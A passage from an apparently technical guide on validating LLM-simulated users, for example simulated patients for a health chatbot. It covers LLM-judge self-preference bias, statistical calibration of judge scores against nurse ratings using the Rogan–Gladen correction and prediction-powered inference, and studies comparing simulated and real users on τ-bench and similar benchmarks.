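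If judge A and simulator A are the same model, the design also can't distinguish self-preference from family preference. The two can differ. In Ng and colleagues' results, GPT-5 favored itself but not the other two OpenAI models. Separating them requires a third simulator, built on another of company A's models.

Company names can be a poor guide to which models are related. If company B trained its simulator on text from company A's model, the simulator's output may also be familiar to judge A. Awuni and colleagues mention a similar problem, *preference leakage*, which arises when a model's training data come from the same source as its judge.

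The agent under test also complicates the comparison, because its replies are in the transcript. In the example, both simulators talk to the same chatbot, so any general bias the judge has toward that chatbot cancels out. But the chatbot may respond differently to a simulator from its own family. To check for this, the developer would have to repeat the whole table with a chatbot from the other company. Bodhwani and colleagues did part of this by replacing their Claude simulator with GPT-5.4, and the judge's ranking of the agents matched their actual success about as well as before (0.93 versus 0.94).

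Finally, the interaction does not detect any bias that both judges share. If both give assistant-like patients higher scores, that bias cancels out when their scores are compared, and only the human ratings can reveal it.

### Reducing the preference

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored almost equally. It measured how often each model picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked an arbitrarily chosen answer from a pair by two other models. The difference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to zero. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. As with the crossed design, some of this may reflect a preference for a style of answer, because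 a judge that both writes and prefers long answers will appear to favor itself.

For four of the models that favored themselves, the researchers replaced the overall verdict with five choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and went with the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat raised that average considerably, with a drop of 69.9%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help, and Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results from it.

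A human-likeness judge could be asked separately whether the patient leaves out relevant facts, misunderstands the advice or changes the subject. These questions should be as easy to check as possible. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria, one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family.

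Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving each one less weight on texts that are very predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues' data give some support to this idea. On average, the judges assigned each word of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to words in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that the 61% is a statistical association and doesn't measure how much of the preference familiarity causes. Weighting also requires access to the judges' word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

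### When every available judge is related

The usual advice is to choose a judge from a different family, which avoids one bias, but the judge may still perform poorly. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged text from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had a false positive rate of 43%, and its kappa with the majority of human raters was at most 0.48, compared with 0.724 between experts. GPT-5.5, also unrelated to Claude, reached a kappa of 0.591.

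Often the developer can't choose an unrelated judge, because they want to compare simulators from every major company or because privacy rules allow patients' messages to go to only one provider. If judges from both companies are available, the developer can average their scores. In the worked table, the averages are 0.75 for simulator A and 0.70 for simulator B, and the gap of 0.05 matches the nurses' gap. The match is exact only because the two biases are equal. If judge A favored its own simulator by 0.16 and judge B by 0.04, the averaged gap would be 0.11, more than twice the true one. The developer should therefore report each judge's scores as well as the average.

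If all the judges come from one company, they are safest to use for comparing versions of the same simulator, such as one model given two sets of instructions. Any fixed preference for that model then affects both versions equally. The judge may still favor one version, because its instructions could make the patient write more like the model's default style, which could be more familiar to the judge. To compare simulators from different companies, or to set a cut-off for choosing a simulator, the developer should rely on the nurses.

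## Correcting judge scores with a human-rated sample

Nurses can't read every transcript each time the simulator changes, but they can read a few hundred. Their verdicts give an estimate of how far off the judge's score is for the whole set. Adjusting the score to correct for that error is called *calibration*.

### Right order, wrong level

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of the transcripts nurses accept as human-like that the judge also accepts. *Specificity* is the share of the transcripts nurses reject that the judge also rejects. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.65. If nurses would accept a share θ (theta) of all the simulated patients, the judge will accept a share p:

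p = 0.80 × θ + (1 − 0.65) × (1 − θ) = 0.35 + 0.45 × θ

If nurses would accept 30% of simulator A's patients and 70% of simulator B's, the judge would accept 48.5% and 66.5%. It ranks the simulators correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 18 and makes A look much better than it is. A simulator would score 35% even if nurses accepted none of its patients, and only 80% if they accepted all of them.

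The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors on both simulators. Good overall agreement with people doesn't guarantee this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters. A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters, who had rated every essay, showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic. If the topics had been simulators, a team relying on the models' scores would have wrongly concluded that one was better.

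In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, such false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. This is probably because a judge's scores give a very precise measurement of its bias when they contain little random error.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for θ:

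θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the health chatbot's developer has 100 transcripts that nurses accepted, of which the judge accepted 80, and 100 that nurses rejected, of which the judge rejected 65. The judge marks 60% of the 1,000 new simulated patients as human-like. The corrected share is

θ = (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56

To check this, suppose nurses would accept 556 of the 1,000. The judge would accept about 445 of those and 155 of the other 444, for a total of 600.

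The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's raw share overestimates the true share when the true share is low and underestimates it when the true share is high. With these error rates, the raw and true shares are equal at about 64%.

The uncertainty is much larger. With n judged transcripts, m₁ that nurses accepted and m₀ that they rejected, the standard error is approximately

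√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.076. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 71%. Other ways of calculating it look far more precise:

| What the developer reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The raw 60%, as if the judge were never wrong | 57% to 63% |
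| The corrected 56%, as if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly | 49% to 62% |
| The corrected 56%, allowing for the 200 human ratings | 41% to 71% |

Only the last interval accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The middle one is an easy mistake to make, because several standard methods treat both values as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human ratings, so having the model judge a million more transcripts would only reduce the margin from 15 points to about 13.5.

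### Why calibration has to be repeated

Suppose the developer switches to a new simulator, and the judge again marks 60% of its patients as human-like. But this simulator writes in a style that the judge likes and nurses don't, so specificity has fallen to 0.45. The same 60% now means

θ = (0.60 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

With the old calibration, the developer would still report 56%. Recalibrating with 200 new ratings would give an estimate of 20%. The interval would be wide, from 0% to about 54%, because a worse judge also makes the correction less precise.

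Changes of this size are realistic. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy at picking out the human speaker fell from 96% to 59% when the AI speakers had a persona. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where reusing a calibration gave a worse estimate than not correcting at all. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the difference by dividing by a small number.

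Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between the two models before using the same calibration for both. This comparison can reveal a problem, but it can also miss one. On math questions, it showed no clear difference between the models, yet the shared calibration still produced a confident estimate of a 9-point gap between two models that were practically tied.

A judge's scores also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in a judge's prompt. More "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by up to 26.8 points, while more "no" examples had no comparable effect. A developer who adds three examples of convincing patients to the prompt therefore has a new judge, even if the model is the same.

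What the developer has to redo depends on what changed:

| Change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | The new judge's verdicts on the transcripts nurses have already rated |
| New simulator or new instructions for it | New human ratings of its transcripts |
| Different patients, such as emergencies instead of routine questions | New human ratings, unless earlier ones cover these patients |
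| New version of the chatbot | A smaller set of new ratings to check for a change, because patients respond to what the chatbot writes |

Rerunning the judge on stored transcripts is cheap, so the developer can do it every month to check whether the provider has changed the model.

Researchers sometimes correct scores for groups they have no human ratings for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 labeled 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. The researchers corrected the results using 164 human-labeled pairs, none of which came from two human reviewers. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4's error rates carry over to pairs from two human reviewers, which the researchers call "plausible but untested". A developer who calibrates a judge on adult patients and then uses it to score simulated teenagers makes the same kind of assumption.

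### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a separate estimate of each error rate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a random sample of the transcripts for nurses to rate. It also works for averages of graded scores:

corrected average = H + λ × (J_unrated − J_rated)

H is the nurses' average score on the transcripts they rated. J_rated and J_unrated are the judge's average scores on those transcripts and on the rest, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the judge's scores get.

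Suppose nurses rate 200 of the 1,000 simulated patients from 1 to 5, and their average rating is 3.4. The judge's average is 4.0 for the same 200 patients and 3.9 for the other 800. Because the judge's scores are slightly higher for the patients the nurses rated, the nurses' average is probably a little too high for the whole set. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.4 + (3.9 − 4.0) = 3.3. With λ = 0.5, it is 3.35, and with λ = 0, it stays at 3.4 because the judge's scores are ignored.

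The judge's tendency to score too high cancels out because it raises both of the judge's averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The original method uses λ = 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to the yes-or-no example, with 200 of the 1,000 transcripts drawn at random for nurses to rate, their formulas give these margins:

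| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±8 points |
| The 200 human ratings alone | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±6 points |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is about half as precise as using the human ratings alone. Real data show a similar gap between the methods. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

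Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can still work when the rated transcripts come from a different batch. Suppose nurses accepted 80% of an earlier batch and the judge accepted 71%, which is 9 points too few. In a new batch, nurses would accept 30% and the judge accepts 48.5%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would add the old 9 points and give 57.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 30%.

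The Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both batches, and Fiedler's results show how badly it can fail when they differ. A developer who can have nurses rate a random sample of the current transcripts should do so and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is suitable when that isn't possible and there is good evidence that the error rates haven't changed.

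A single λ can waste information when scores are graded. For example, nurses may see little difference between patients the judge scores 4 and 5, but a large one between those it scores 2 and 3. The developer can instead estimate the nurses' average rating separately for each judge score. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that this gave narrower intervals when the relationship between judge scores and human ratings wasn't a straight line.

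A developer who wants the share of patients at each rating, not just the average, can use Lee and colleagues' extension of Rogan–Gladen. It replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each rating to items with a given human rating. In their simulation with six categories, the judge overused the middle of the scale, putting 312 of 1,000 items in a category where 250 belonged. The correction lowered the estimate to 265. But a five-point scale has 20 error rates to estimate, so rare ratings need many more transcripts.

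### How many ratings to buy

Judge verdicts alone, however many, can't replace human ratings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a judge compares texts that differ in both quality and presentation, we can't tell from its choices how much each one mattered. If simulator A writes shorter messages and wins more often, its simulated patients may be more convincing, or the judge may just favor short messages.

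The value of adding a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ratings. With m human ratings and N transcripts in total, PPI++ is about as precise as

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human ratings alone. In the yes-or-no example, ρ² is about 0.21, so 200 ratings are worth about 240. With unlimited judge verdicts, they would be worth about 253.

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the gain is about 1.5-fold, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The judge in the example is only just above that lower limit. For a margin of 5 points, the developer would need about 380 human ratings without the judge and about 325 with it. At five minutes per rating, the difference is less than five hours of the nurses' time. A judge with a ρ² of 0.6 would reduce the number of ratings to about 200. With Rogan–Gladen, no number of ratings would be enough, because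 the uncertainty from the 1,000 judged transcripts alone gives a margin of about 7 points.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition, such as each simulator. That is enough for the statistics to work but usually too few for a useful answer, because 30 yes-or-no ratings alone have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Improving the judge may help only up to a point. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* has the subtitle "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", which would mean that a judge can at best double the value of the human ratings. The paper is about evaluating frontier models, where the judge may be no better than the model it evaluates. It's unclear whether the same limit holds for judges of human-likeness.

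### Which transcripts to rate

The developer should draw the transcripts at random from the set the score describes. If nurses rated only the transcripts that are hard for the judge, the correction would be wrong for the rest, because the judge makes more mistakes on the hard ones. The developer can still include extra transcripts from rare groups, such as frightened patients, and reweight the results.

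Most versions of prediction-powered inference also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the ratings, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A developer who chooses each new transcript based on earlier ratings therefore needs an extension designed for adaptive sampling. As when measuring agreement, the developer should also tune the judge's prompt on transcripts outside the human-rated sample, or the correction will be too small.

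If the nurses have time for 300 ratings, rating 300 transcripts once each gives a more precise average than rating 100 transcripts three times each. But the developer also needs to know how much nurses disagree, so several nurses should rate each transcript in a subset of perhaps 50. The developer should also spread the transcripts over as many nurses as possible, because giving an unusually strict nurse more transcripts doesn't average out her strictness.

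### When nurses disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each verdict or have a rule for settling disagreements. For human-likeness, the choice of rule can change the result substantially. Suppose three out of five nurses accept every simulated patient as human-like and the other two reject every one. A majority vote would rate 100% of the patients human-like, while averaging the individual verdicts would give 60%.

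Averaging the nurses' ratings is usually better for measuring perceived human-likeness, because the average estimates how often a randomly chosen nurse would accept a randomly chosen patient. A majority vote makes more sense when the question has a factual answer, such as whether the patient misunderstood a dose, and raters disagree mostly because some of them made mistakes. The developer should choose between the two before seeing the ratings, and measure the judge's errors against the one chosen.

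Sometimes a nurse thinks both answers are reasonable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), forcing raters to pick one can make a judge look like the best available when it is among the worst, because people and judges resolve ambiguous cases differently. The developer can let nurses mark "could go either way" and report how often they choose it. If emergency nurses accept 70% of the patients and community nurses accept 40%, reporting both figures is more informative than reporting a corrected average of 55%.

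### What calibration can't repair

Correction can't make a judge near chance useful. If sensitivity is 0.52 and specificity is 0.50, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by 0.02, so a one-point change in the judge's score moves the corrected result by 50 points. PPI++ avoids this instability by giving such a judge almost no weight, but the developer is then relying almost entirely on the human ratings.

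The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the judge always gives the same answer. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected count was still zero. Likewise, if a judge accepts all 1,000 simulated patients, the formula will never give less than 100%.

Calibration corrects the overall share but not the individual verdicts. In the example, nurses would accept about 111 of the 400 patients the judge rejected, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. The corrected share can also hide large errors in a subgroup. If the judge accepts 90% of the convincing calm patients but only 40% of the convincing frightened ones, its overall sensitivity can still be 0.80. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, which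 requires enough human ratings in each group.

Finally, every correction treats the human ratings as the truth. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* notes that methods that correct for a judge's error rates assume the calibration set is sound. If nurses take "human-like" to mean calm and coherent, calibration will give the developer a good estimate of how many simulated patients are calm and coherent, and more ratings will only make that estimate more precise. The developer can check for this by mixing real pilot transcripts in with the simulated ones. If nurses rate most of the frightened real patients as not human-like, the developer should fix the rating instructions before correcting any scores.

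## Checking whether human-looking simulations give the right results

With calibration, the health chatbot's developer can learn what share of simulated patients nurses would accept as human-like. But the simulation is meant to predict how the chatbot will do with real patients, and that prediction can be wrong even if the simulated patients look human. Liu and colleagues, whose realsim framework compares real and simulated users, expected chatbots to look better in simulation than they are, but did not measure the difference. Measuring it requires people and simulators to do the same tasks with the same chatbot.

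### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues made this comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In each task, a customer wants something, such as to exchange a keyboard, and the agent has to follow company rules and make the right changes in a database. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer instead and collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the agent in both the human and simulated conversations.

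The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, and the highest was 77.8%. A company that relied on the most favorable simulator would have expected the agent to fail in 22% of conversations, but it failed in 36% of those with people.

Zhou and colleagues describe the simulations as an "easy mode". Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer answered each question in full and finished in three turns, while the person typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight.

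A simulator can lower the agent's success rate without being more realistic. The agent succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with each of the four models that developers had trained to imitate people or users, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

The human figure is not exact either. The participants were playing customers and had no real problem to solve. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged the role-play good and the survey answers thoughtful. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject conversations with confused participants, the real success rate could be below 63.6%, which would make the gap even wider.

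### Whose verdict counts as the result

τ-bench decides automatically whether a task succeeded, mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. The people who had played the customers often disagreed. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes.

Both the customer's judgment and the automatic check can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy with the wrong refund, and a patient may be grateful for dangerous advice. The automatic check can reject a solution that would have suited the customer. A team therefore has to choose the outcome it cares about first, then measure it the same way for people and simulators.

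A language model's opinion of the agent is a poor substitute for the customer's. A survey after each conversation asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, or 55% of the two-point range, so people's average must have been below "partially". GPT-5.1 also rated its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed.

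The 1.11-point difference shows that a model can judge a conversation very differently from the person who took part in it. Because it concerns how human the *agent* seemed, it isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 would overrate simulated customers.

### The User-Sim Index and a scripted customer

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

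The four D scores cover behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. *ECE*, the expected calibration error, measures outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, find the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps. Eval measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's.

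Each D score averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The formula can give very low scores for small differences in rare behaviors. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so GPT-5-mini scores 0 for clarification even though the difference is less than one message in a hundred.

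When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the index averaged 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

Because the behavioral scores come from word counts and text patterns, they avoid the biases of an LLM judge. But a script could produce the right counts without behaving like a customer. A script that matched every count exactly would score 100 on the behavioral parts of the index, while real people average about 92 when compared with one another.

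The counts use only the customer's messages, so they don't measure whether a message answers the agent's question. Shuffling a customer's messages would affect only the few counts that concern the opening of the conversation, though it is one of the edits a human-likeness judge should notice.

The other two parts of the index don't prevent this. Suppose a script scores 95 on each D score, the agent never succeeds with it, and its survey answers earn an Eval of 50. Its calibration error would equal the agent's whole success rate with people, 0.636, so the index would be

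(4 × 95 + 36.4 + 50) / 6 = 77.7

A simulated customer that no agent could help would rank above all 31 simulators on the index. This flaw doesn't affect the success rates of 63.6% and 77.8%, which are calculated without the index. Zhou and colleagues treat the index as a summary and recommend reporting behavior, outcomes and ratings separately. Replacing a judge with word counts makes a measurement easier to check and repeat, but the team still needs evidence that the counts measure realism.

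### Does human-like behavior predict the right success rate?

With the separate parts, we can check whether the simulators that behave most like people also give the most accurate success rates. These are the averages of the four D scores, with the calibration errors in percentage points:

| Customer | Behavior score | Calibration error | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 91.7 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
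| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9 | 8.6 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 29th of 31 simulators on human-like behavior but had the smallest calibration error, equal to the error between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranked second on behavior and 26th on calibration. Across all 31, the rank correlation between human-like behavior and accurate success rates was only about 0.13.

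With 31 simulators, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Many of the calibration errors also differ by only two or three points, about as much as they vary between groups of human participants, and this noise would hide a weak relationship. But if human-like behavior were a good guide to accurate results, the relationship would probably have shown up here.

Making a simulator behave more like a person can make its results worse. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, and the simulator gave less of its information in its first two messages. But it now expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

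### A correct average that hides errors

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. Each person did four. GPT-4o was the agent, and for comparison it also played the customer. With simulated customers, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time:

| People | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of the simulation (points) |
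|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation's overall success rate was almost exactly right, but its success rates at each difficulty level were off by an average of 11.7 points. With all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. Errors like these partly canceled out in the overall rate.

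Some of this pattern is probably an artifact. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with simulated customers and sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded. An agent that would succeed at a task 30% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of failing it all five times. The hardest group therefore contains some tasks that the agent failed partly by chance, and it would have done better on them in a second round of simulations too. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing difficulty on the average over all their simulators.

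The gap between the two groups of Americans doesn't depend on this sorting. The agent's success rate was 11.2 points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But everyone in that group was Black and everyone in the other was White, so the gap may not be due entirely to dialect. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

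A simulation that gives one success rate can't be right for both groups. If the health chatbot's simulated patients all write standard English, the results may be accurate for some real patients and far too optimistic for others.

The simulated customers were similar to people in some obvious ways. They wrote 13.4 words per message, compared with about 12.5 for the US participants, and their conversations were only slightly longer. The failures were different, though. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who had caused the failure:

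| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would mostly work on the agent's own errors and might not notice that the agent handles misunderstandings badly.

Simple fixes reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, so Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite. The error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

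The choice of simulator also affects the result. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgraded its simulator while working on its agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Simulated users can still rank assistants

A simulation that gets agents' success rates wrong may still rank several agents correctly. The best evidence comes from *SimulatorArena*, which contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. The people got help with a math problem or with writing a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. For each conversation, GPT-4o played the same user with another copy of the assistant, and a language model rated the result.

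The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each task, and compared each group's average ratings from people and from simulations. With basic instructions, the rank correlation was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of the user, with details such as message length, grammar and what the user already understood, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles also made the messages more realistic, so in this case human-likeness and agreement with human ratings improved together. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

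Much of the 0.70 rank correlation for documents could come from recognizing two weak assistants. People rated most of the assistants about equally on documents, but rated two small Phi-3 models lower. If people and a simulation both put the six Phi-3 groups last, and the simulation ordered the other 21 groups at random, the rank correlation would already be about 0.52. A developer usually has to choose between two good versions, so the 0.70 may overstate how much the simulation would help.

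The researchers also extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator then imitated. A developer with a new product has no real conversations to draw on and would have to make up the profiles or borrow them from another product. Different profiles worked best for the two tasks, so a profile that works in one setting needs to be checked again in another.

### Reacting to a bad agent

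Developers use simulated users to test agents that real users haven't tried yet, so the simulators have to react realistically to behavior they have never seen. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google. The researchers had 897 people shop for clothes with a chatbot and sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, brought up irrelevant trivia and searched poorly. The participants didn't know there were two chatbots. On average, they reported more frustration with the bad one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

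The researchers then compared three simulators. One had only written instructions, another also looked up similar real conversations as examples, and the third had been trained on real conversations. The examples and training data came only from conversations with the good chatbot. When talking to the bad chatbot, the two simulators that used real conversations became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. In a separate article on *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the simulator with only written instructions mostly failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

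Yet a classifier that the researchers had trained to recognize simulated conversations detected all three, giving them an average human-likeness score of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. It may have relied on details that don't affect how a shopping conversation goes, since a simple program using only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulator can therefore be easy to detect and still react to a bad agent in roughly the right way. The reverse can also happen, as with the simulated programmers who passed for real ones but accepted almost anything a new coding agent did.

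The evidence for realistic reactions has some weaknesses. A language model judged how frustrated the simulated users were, but on real conversations it exaggerated the difference between the two chatbots. Its ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with the frustration people reported, although human readers did no better. The drop in accepted recommendations among real shoppers was not statistically significant, so it is an unreliable standard for judging the simulators. The study also included only one kind of bad chatbot.

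Meshi and colleagues did not test whether the more realistic simulators led to better decisions about the agent, and they call the degree of realism needed an open question. They cite earlier work by Nolwenn Bernard and Krisztian Balog, which found that the simulator most similar to people isn't necessarily the best at predicting a system's performance. Even two measures of realism can give different results, as with MirrorBench's top-rated simulators, which had unrealistic vocabularies.

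### When the two groups are no longer the same people

Suppose the health chatbot's developer compares two versions of the chatbot by giving both the same 1,000 patient briefs. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated patients may not stay the same across the two versions, even though the experiment's appeal is that every patient tries both.

A brief leaves out most of a person's life, and the model fills in the rest to fit the conversation. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may play him as a serious athlete with the first coach, who discusses exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active with the second, who speaks more generally. If he prefers the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have turned him into someone who is easier to please.

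The same could happen with the chatbot. Suppose the briefs don't list the patients' other medicines. Version A asks detailed questions about drugs, so 60% of its simulated patients turn out to take several, compared with 40% for version B. Both versions give dangerous advice to 4% of patients who take several medicines and to 1% of the others:

version A: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.8%

version B: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%

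Version B looks safer, although both versions are equally safe for any given patient. In a trial with real patients, random assignment would make the two groups similar on average, because a chatbot can't change which medicines someone was already taking. A human-likeness judge wouldn't detect the problem, since every patient in both groups could be believable.

Lin and colleagues detect such drift with *negative controls*, which are facts about a person that the experiment can't affect. In two of their experiments, simulated users talked about a book or a movie with an agent that praised or criticized it. The researchers then asked the users about their race, citizenship and political views, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one question couldn't influence the next. For most of the models, the answers depended on which agent the user had talked to.

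Small differences are weak evidence of drift, because chance also produces them. If a question has two equally common answers and each group answers it 30 times, the groups will differ by about 10 percentage points on average even with no drift. Some controls are also doubtful. An experiment might influence how a real person describes their politics, so race and citizenship are safer controls.

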